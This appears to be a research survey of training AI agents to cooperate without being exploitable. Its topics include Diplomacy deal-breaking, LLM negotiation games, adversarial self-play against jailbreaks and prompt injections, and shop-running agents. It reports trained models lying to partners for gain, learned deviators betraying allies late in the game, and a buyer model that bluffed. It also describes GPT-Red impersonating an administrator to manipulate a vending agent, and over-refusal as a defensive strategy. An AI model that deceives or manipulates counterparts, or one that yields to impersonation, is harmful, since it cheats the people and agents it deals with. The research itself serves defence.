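| Response to a demand for Stravinsky | Each player's score with a sincere partner | A bluffer's best choice | Main agent's score with that bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 2 | Stravinsky | 2 |
| Always refuse | 0 | Bach | 4 |
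| Accept 45% of the time | 0.9 | Bach | 4 |
| Offer a coin toss, otherwise accept 70% of the time | 1.4 | Coin toss | 3 |

The occasional refusals deter bluffers, but a sincere partner loses as much from them as the main agent does. A main agent that starts from a more moderate idea of fairness can accept the other norm more often, but it gets a smaller share when its partner gives way.

To teach such a response, the league would have to contain both adaptive and sincere partners. If every partner adapts, a policy of always refusing earns 4, the same as a policy of accepting 45% of the time, so training doesn't favour the milder policy. Adding sincere partners makes the milder policy earn more than always refusing. But if sincere partners make up more than about 65% of the league, the main agent earns even more by always accepting. Frozen exploiters also push it towards always accepting,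 because they never stop demanding Stravinsky.

### Obstinate partners and their imitators

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models how a few obstinate players, who never lower their demands, affect ordinary bargainers. Flexible players can pretend to be obstinate, so each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. This delays agreement, but the delay disappears as obstinate players become very rare.

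For example, suppose two flexible players each demand 60% of a sum that loses value at a rate of 10% per month. A player who concedes immediately gets 40%. A player who waits loses about 4 percentage points a month but gains 20 if the other side concedes, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side concedes at a rate of at least 0.2 per month. In equilibrium, both concede at exactly that rate, so each can expect 40% of the original sum, and the remaining fifth is lost to delay. If they each demand 80%, each can expect only 20%.

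Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model with human subjects in a paper also called *Bargaining and Reputation*. When they introduced obstinate bargainers, some subjects imitated them, as the theory predicts, while others made opening demands that accommodated them. Overall, though, subjects demanded too much too often, and their conflicts lasted longer than predicted. Exploiters that insist on their demands might likewise teach some agents to give in and others to become insistent too.

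A concession can also affect later negotiations. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models a player involved in two disputes at once. Any concession reveals that the player is willing to bend, which immediately ends both disputes. A developer who deploys many copies of one agent could face a similar problem, because partners who see one copy give in can expect the same from the others.

### A population-trained negotiator meets people

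The closest test of league-style training in bargaining used human partners. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, used PSRO, the pool-building method behind Savcı's league, to train more than 100 agents to play Deal or No Deal. In this game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a few books, hats and basketballs. Each knows only its own values for the items. The items are worth 10 points in total to each player, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten turns.

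The agents differed in how they weighted the pool of opponents and in what their search maximised. Li and colleagues paired them with each other to identify the two most competitive agents, the most cooperative and the fairest. These four and an agent trained by ordinary self-play then negotiated with 129 people, who earned money for every point.

| Agent | Agent's score | Human's score | Average of the two |
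|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, first version | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive, second version | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Self-play | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| Most cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fairest | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |

Pairs of people averaged 6.93 points each, and only the fairest agent came close to that. The competitive agents lowered their partners' scores without earning more themselves. Training against a pool of best responses can therefore produce a good or a poor partner for strangers, depending on how developers set up and select the agents.

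Li and colleagues did not train exploiters against the finished agents. The fairest agent earned 1.4 points less than its human partners, so a trained exploiter might have gotten much more from it than they did.

### Keeping and breaking agreements in Diplomacy

A negotiator must also decide whether to keep a deal it has made. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied broken promises in a game where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They took existing agents that played without communicating and let pairs of them make deals about the next turn. One protocol let two players agree not to attack each other, and the other let them agree on the exact moves both would make.

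The agents simulated the next turn with and without a deal. When choosing among sets of moves, they looked for the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains, known as the Nash welfare function. Agents that kept their deals won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when they could agree on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often when they could only agree on peace.

These agents kept every deal, which left them open to exploitation. Conditional deviators agreed to the same deals, assumed their partners would keep them, and broke their own promises whenever they expected to gain by doing so. They won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their word.

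Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Binary negotiators made no further deals with a player that had broken one with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning agents also retaliated for the rest of the game. Instead of maximising their own chance of winning, V_own, they chose moves that maximised

V_own − α × V_deviator,

with α set to 1, so that lowering the deviator's chance of winning counted as much as raising their own. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

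### Deviators that learn when to cheat

These deviators broke deals for even a slight advantage and provoked retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a learned deviator, which kept its deals until the immediate gain from cheating was above one threshold and its victims' ability to retaliate was below another. They searched for the thresholds at which it won most often against six sanctioning agents, playing over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds.

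| | Peace deals | Deals on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Learned deviator's advantage in wins over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Share of deals it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

If every game had a single winner, the learned deviator's 1.7% advantage would mean winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.3% for each sanctioning agent. It had almost stopped cheating, but it still betrayed its partners when they had little time or strength left to respond. Savcı's learning exploiter also waited until the end to cheat.

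This test of exploitability is useful but limited. The deviator adapted to fixed defenders, but the search varied only two thresholds, so an exploiter that could change its whole strategy might find a larger weakness. The researchers also did not train the sanctioning agents against the learned deviator, so the experiment does not show whether further rounds of league training would have removed the deviator's remaining advantage.

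The defence did not hurt performance with honest partners, because sanctioning agents behaved exactly like ordinary negotiators until someone broke a deal. Each deal listed the permitted moves, so every breach was visible and the agents could avoid false accusations. All the agents also used the same method to judge which deals were good. An agent could not use sanctions of this kind to tell whether a partner that refused a deal was an exploiter or had a different idea of fairness.

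Sanctioning also lowers the sanctioning agents' own returns when many players break their deals. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one. Agents that kept learning might start breaking deals or stop punishing others who did, and the protection could gradually disappear.

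## Experiments with language-model agents

In the Diplomacy experiments, a broken deal was always visible. But agents built on language models negotiate in ordinary language, so a partner can lie about what it wants, plead for a better price or pretend to be someone else. Exploiters also have far more options to search. A player can make only 1,024 sequences of moves over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, while a 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible forms. Most of these are nonsense, and an exploiter that tried words at random would never find the ones that work, so it has to start from a model that already writes and argues well.

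Piche and colleagues showed that models trained on summed rewards are easy to exploit. They also tried to train models that cooperate without being exploitable, using three games with two players and ten rounds each.

### Coins, hats and hidden hands

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The game is probably in language models' training data, so the researchers left out its name and called the moves A and B.

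In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both agents know all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one agent than to the other. Each agent states how many of each kind it wants. If the requests exceed the supply, the agents share the items in proportion to their requests.

Trust-and-Split adds private information and messages. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other cannot see. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one free-form message, and then both request coins simultaneously. Afterwards both see the hands and the requests, which reveals any lie before the next round.

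Honest agents can give all ten coins to the winner of each round, who then gets 100 points. The agents win equally often, so each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all the coins, they get five each. Five coins are worth 50 points to one agent and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 points per round.

### How ordinary training taught greed

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent's own points as its reward. Models from every family ended up with the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models had been more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

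The researchers then used the same kind of training to build an exploiter. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a much smaller model against it in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain at its partner's expense, and the gap kept widening. It sometimes lied about which hand beat which, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the lie and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had the same result after about 150 steps. Both target models date from 2025 and used little reasoning, so newer models may be harder to fool.

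When told to play tit-for-tat, an untrained model followed the instruction well enough in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

### Advantage Alignment

The method that worked, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. It needs far less computation than LOLA, whose compute requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters.

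An advantage measures how much better or worse things go after a move than they usually would. To estimate it, Piche and colleagues played a group of games with the same random events and compared each result with the average of the others. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage, Aₜ, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγ Bₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. Bₜ is the partner's advantage, γ is a number below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum shows how well the agent has been doing lately. If it has done well, training favours moves that help the partner, and if it has done badly, training favours moves that hurt the partner.

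In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose the partner defected in the previous round, which left the agent with an advantage of −3. The agent now defects, which is worth +1 to itself and −2 to its partner. The sum is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, and the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × (−2.7) = 2.43. The total is 3.43, so training strongly reinforces the retaliation. If the previous round had instead gone well, with an advantage of +3, the added term would be −2.43 and the total −1.43, so training would discourage the same defection.

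When β is too large, agents can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably moved agents away from greedy play in each game. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, but the trained agent needs only its own observations.

### Results with partners and cheats

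The table shows average points per round in the two splitting games, with the first-named agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained on summed rewards, and the greedy agents were models trained on their own rewards.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
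| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost 0.5 points in Split No-Comm and 1.3 in Trust-and-Split on Lerer and Peysakhovich's Safety score, with a second greedy agent as the benchmark, while the cooperators lost 14.2 and 10. Greedy partners still gained slightly, but much less than they could have earned by cooperating.

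In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator earned 37.1 points with an Advantage Alignment agent, compared with 49.9 with another cooperator, and the pair's joint total fell from almost 100 to 82. The Advantage Alignment agents had learned to protect themselves, but they also took some advantage of partners that never retaliated, as did many of the agents trained in small repeated dilemmas.

Some of the shortfall when agents play their copies comes from failed training runs, since two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents. If both scored 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46 of the possible 50 with their copies. The researchers always paired agents from the same run, so the results don't show whether two separately trained reciprocators would cooperate.

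Piche and colleagues also froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new exploiters against them. These exploiters found nothing better than cooperation, although the same training had quickly taught an exploiter to cheat GPT-OSS-120B. This is strong evidence of deterrence, although a longer search might have found a way to exploit the agents. Each exploiter trained for about 12 hours on one GPU, while the agents had trained for about 48 hours.

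So far the method has produced cooperation only in Qwen2.5 models. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, another open model, broke down and began to produce malformed text.

### Past selves instead of exploiters

Each of these agents played half of its training games against its current self and half against older versions drawn from a buffer, which resembles a league's pool of frozen past agents. Training included no dedicated exploiter, unlike Best Response Shaping, which includes an opponent that looks for the best reply.

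Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows the average points per round when copies of an agent play each other, over three runs.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Past selves, but β = 0 | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

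Without past selves as opponents, agents in Split No-Comm fell back to the greedy payoff, but results in the other two games hardly changed. With past selves but no added term, agents became greedy in every run. A varied pool of opponents therefore helped in one game but did not produce cooperation by itself. In Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a pool was enough to produce cooperation, but it contained random strategies that behaved very differently from the learning agents. A buffer of past selves that are all becoming greedy is much less varied.

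Exploiters might still improve these agents by looking for the small gains that greedy partners made in Trust-and-Split, or for lies that the current version of an agent never tells. But exploiters would not correct the agents' treatment of trusting partners, which depends on the benign partners in the pool and on whether the reward counts the partners' points.

### Training against learned attackers

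Researchers have already used learned exploiters to train language models, but for a different problem, defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model break its rules. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the general scheme, in which two agents learn from opposing objectives, so that each one's progress makes the other's task harder.

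A model that refuses every request cannot be jailbroken, just as an agent that always defects cannot lose much to a cheater. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore a measure of defensive play.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests, making harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. The defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker wins if it provokes either a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal.

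Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of the basic zero-sum game gives a safe answer to every possible request. The argument resembles the one for security values. A refusal always scores 0, so the defender can guarantee itself at least 0. If any request led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that request and push the defender below its guarantee, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. But a defender that refuses everything also meets this guarantee, and one that faced only attacks could learn to do so, so they made half of the 26,000 starting requests harmless.

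The next table shows how the models handled disguised requests before and after training.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6%, 53.9% | 99.2%, 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4%, 48.9% | 99.2%, 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2%, 37.2% | 99.2%, 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.5%, 21.4% | 98.4%, 93.6% |

Training made the models refuse a few more of the harmless requests in this test. In another test, with undisguised harmless requests that sound dangerous, all four models answered slightly more than before. Training therefore caused little over-refusal. The Llama model lost some quality in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against a reference model fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

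Other ways of hardening a model reduce its willingness to answer harmless requests much more. A method called LLM-LAT stopped nearly all harmful answers from the Llama model, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered in the second test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. LLM-LAT would have ranked first in a test of robustness alone. The attacker-defender method avoided this problem only when each side reasoned privately before writing. Without this step, the Llama model answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests.

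Attackers that kept learning were also more useful than a fixed collection of attacks. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on fixed attacks, 50.5% of the disguised attacks still succeeded, compared with 37.2% after self-play. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

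The hardened models remained vulnerable to attackers that could adapt to them. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans attacks over several messages, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model in 76% of cases before training and 66% afterwards. As in Go, defences learned against one set of opponents protected only partly against others.

### Teams under attack

Attackers can also target teams of agents, where a single corrupted member may mislead the rest. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained teams of three defending agents together with attackers. The defenders earned reward for safe answers and for solving their tasks. The attackers had no initial attack strategy, so they first learned from about 4,000 prepared examples.

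One attack gives a team member a malicious personality. When every agent could message every other, this attack led untrained teams of 7-billion-parameter models to a harmful final answer in 34% of cases. It never succeeded against the trained teams. Accuracy on mathematics, science and programming tasks fell by at most 3% for the smaller models and rose for the larger ones. Training against evolving attackers instead of fixed ones reduced successful attacks by 12% in one of three scenarios and only slightly in the others.

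The final answers made the trained teams look safer than their individual members were. Under another attack, only 3% of a trained team's final answers were harmful, but 45% of its agents had behaved unsafely at some point in the conversation.

Pan and colleagues also saw signs of defensive play. In their method, each defender learns from how its reward compares with the average for all defenders. Without this comparison, the defenders' answers became about 13% shorter in the last 50 training steps. The researchers interpret this as overcompensation, in which agents say less to reduce their risk and leave tasks incomplete.

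### One attacker and many defenders

The largest experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker against a population of defender models that were learning at the same time. It used an amount of compute comparable to a large reinforcement-learning run for one of the company's main models. The attacker earned reward for causing a real failure, and the defenders earned reward for resisting the attacker and finishing their assigned task.

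This arrangement reverses the usual league, because most of the population are defenders. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender, but it learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses when it faced many that resisted different attacks. A league for cooperative agents could likewise keep its exploiters varied by giving them several different main agents to exploit.

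Wallace and colleagues also had to stop the attacker from ruining the task, as adversaries in shared-reward games do. The attacker could change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and invalid attacks earned no reward. When it replaced an image the defender needed, the new image still had to contain the information required for the task.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. In an exercise unlike GPT-Red's training, fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 on withheld attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, which they had chosen to be difficult, and it resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), states that the training did not affect normal capabilities or results on tests of over-refusal, but gives no figures.

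GPT-Red could try out attacks on GPT-5.6 before choosing one, so the test was harder than replaying old attacks. But Wallace and colleagues do not report training the attacker further against the finished model, which is the kind of test that hardened versions of KataGo failed.

Newer methods extend the same idea. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) alternates between training the attacker and the defender, and scores the defender separately on attacks and harmless requests. In *AgentSafeEvo* (October 2026), the attacker creates whole tasks for agents that use tools, covering several types of attack.

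These experiments show that training against learned exploiters can make language models more resistant to attacks with little loss of usefulness to ordinary users, provided that training also rewards useful work. They provide less evidence about social dilemmas. A model that detects an injected instruction should always ignore it and continue with its task, but an agent whose trade partner cheats has to decide how strongly to retaliate and when to forgive, because future trade may still benefit both. None of these attack experiments trained or tested that decision.

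### A buyer that learned to bluff

Price bargaining comes closer to that situation, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a seller played by the same original model. The buyer has a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

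(B − P) / |B − C|.

With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a buyer who agrees to a price of $35 earns 0.75 points. The buyer earns 0 if the two sides fail to agree and loses 1 point for offering more than the budget.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, but sellers rejected them so often that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its opening offers. Later it lowered them again, but by then it had learned to keep the seller negotiating. In one negotiation, the buyer had $56 to spend, offered $10 and eventually paid $30, after telling the seller that it could go no higher. It learned to bluff without being taught, because bluffing increased its reward.

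| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Played by GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Refuses nearly every offer | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The begging, insulting and stubborn sellers tested the buyer's resistance to manipulation, and it had met none of them in training. The buyer kept most of its advantage against the begging seller but earned little from the stubborn one. These sellers followed written instructions, so an exploiter trained against this buyer might find a better approach than theirs.

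With the neutral seller, the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both reached a deal in 92% of negotiations. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal only 75% of the time, compared with 91% for a GPT-5.4 buyer. The trained buyer earned a higher average reward, but more of its negotiations failed, and the seller also gained nothing when they did. Liu, Chen and colleagues rewarded only the buyer's share, so training discouraged harming the seller only when this endangered a profitable deal.

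### Shops and simulated markets

In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop for employees, with help from Andon Labs, which built the equipment. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff exploited the model by persuading it to sell goods below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and fixed procedures for checking prices largely eliminated loss-making weeks in the second phase.

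The shopkeeper still believed customers too readily. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI manager. The shopkeeper accepted this and eventually announced that another employee was now the real chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

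Adding the AI manager did little to protect the shop. It reduced discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a more deliberate attack by GPT-Red on a similar vending machine in OpenAI's own office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then posed as an administrator and persuaded the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

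Larger markets raise the same problem. In November 2025, Microsoft and Arizona State University released Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which some agents shop for customers and others represent competing businesses. The technical report, *Magentic Marketplace*, measures how much customers benefit and how easily other agents manipulate their shopping agents. The strongest models could come close to the best possible result for customers. But TechRadar's *Microsoft built a fake online marketplace* reports that business agents easily influenced the shopping agents, and that having many options slowed the shopping agents down. According to the researchers' paper, as quoted by digit.fyi, some models were more susceptible to manipulation than others, and the gaps in performance widened as the markets became more complex.
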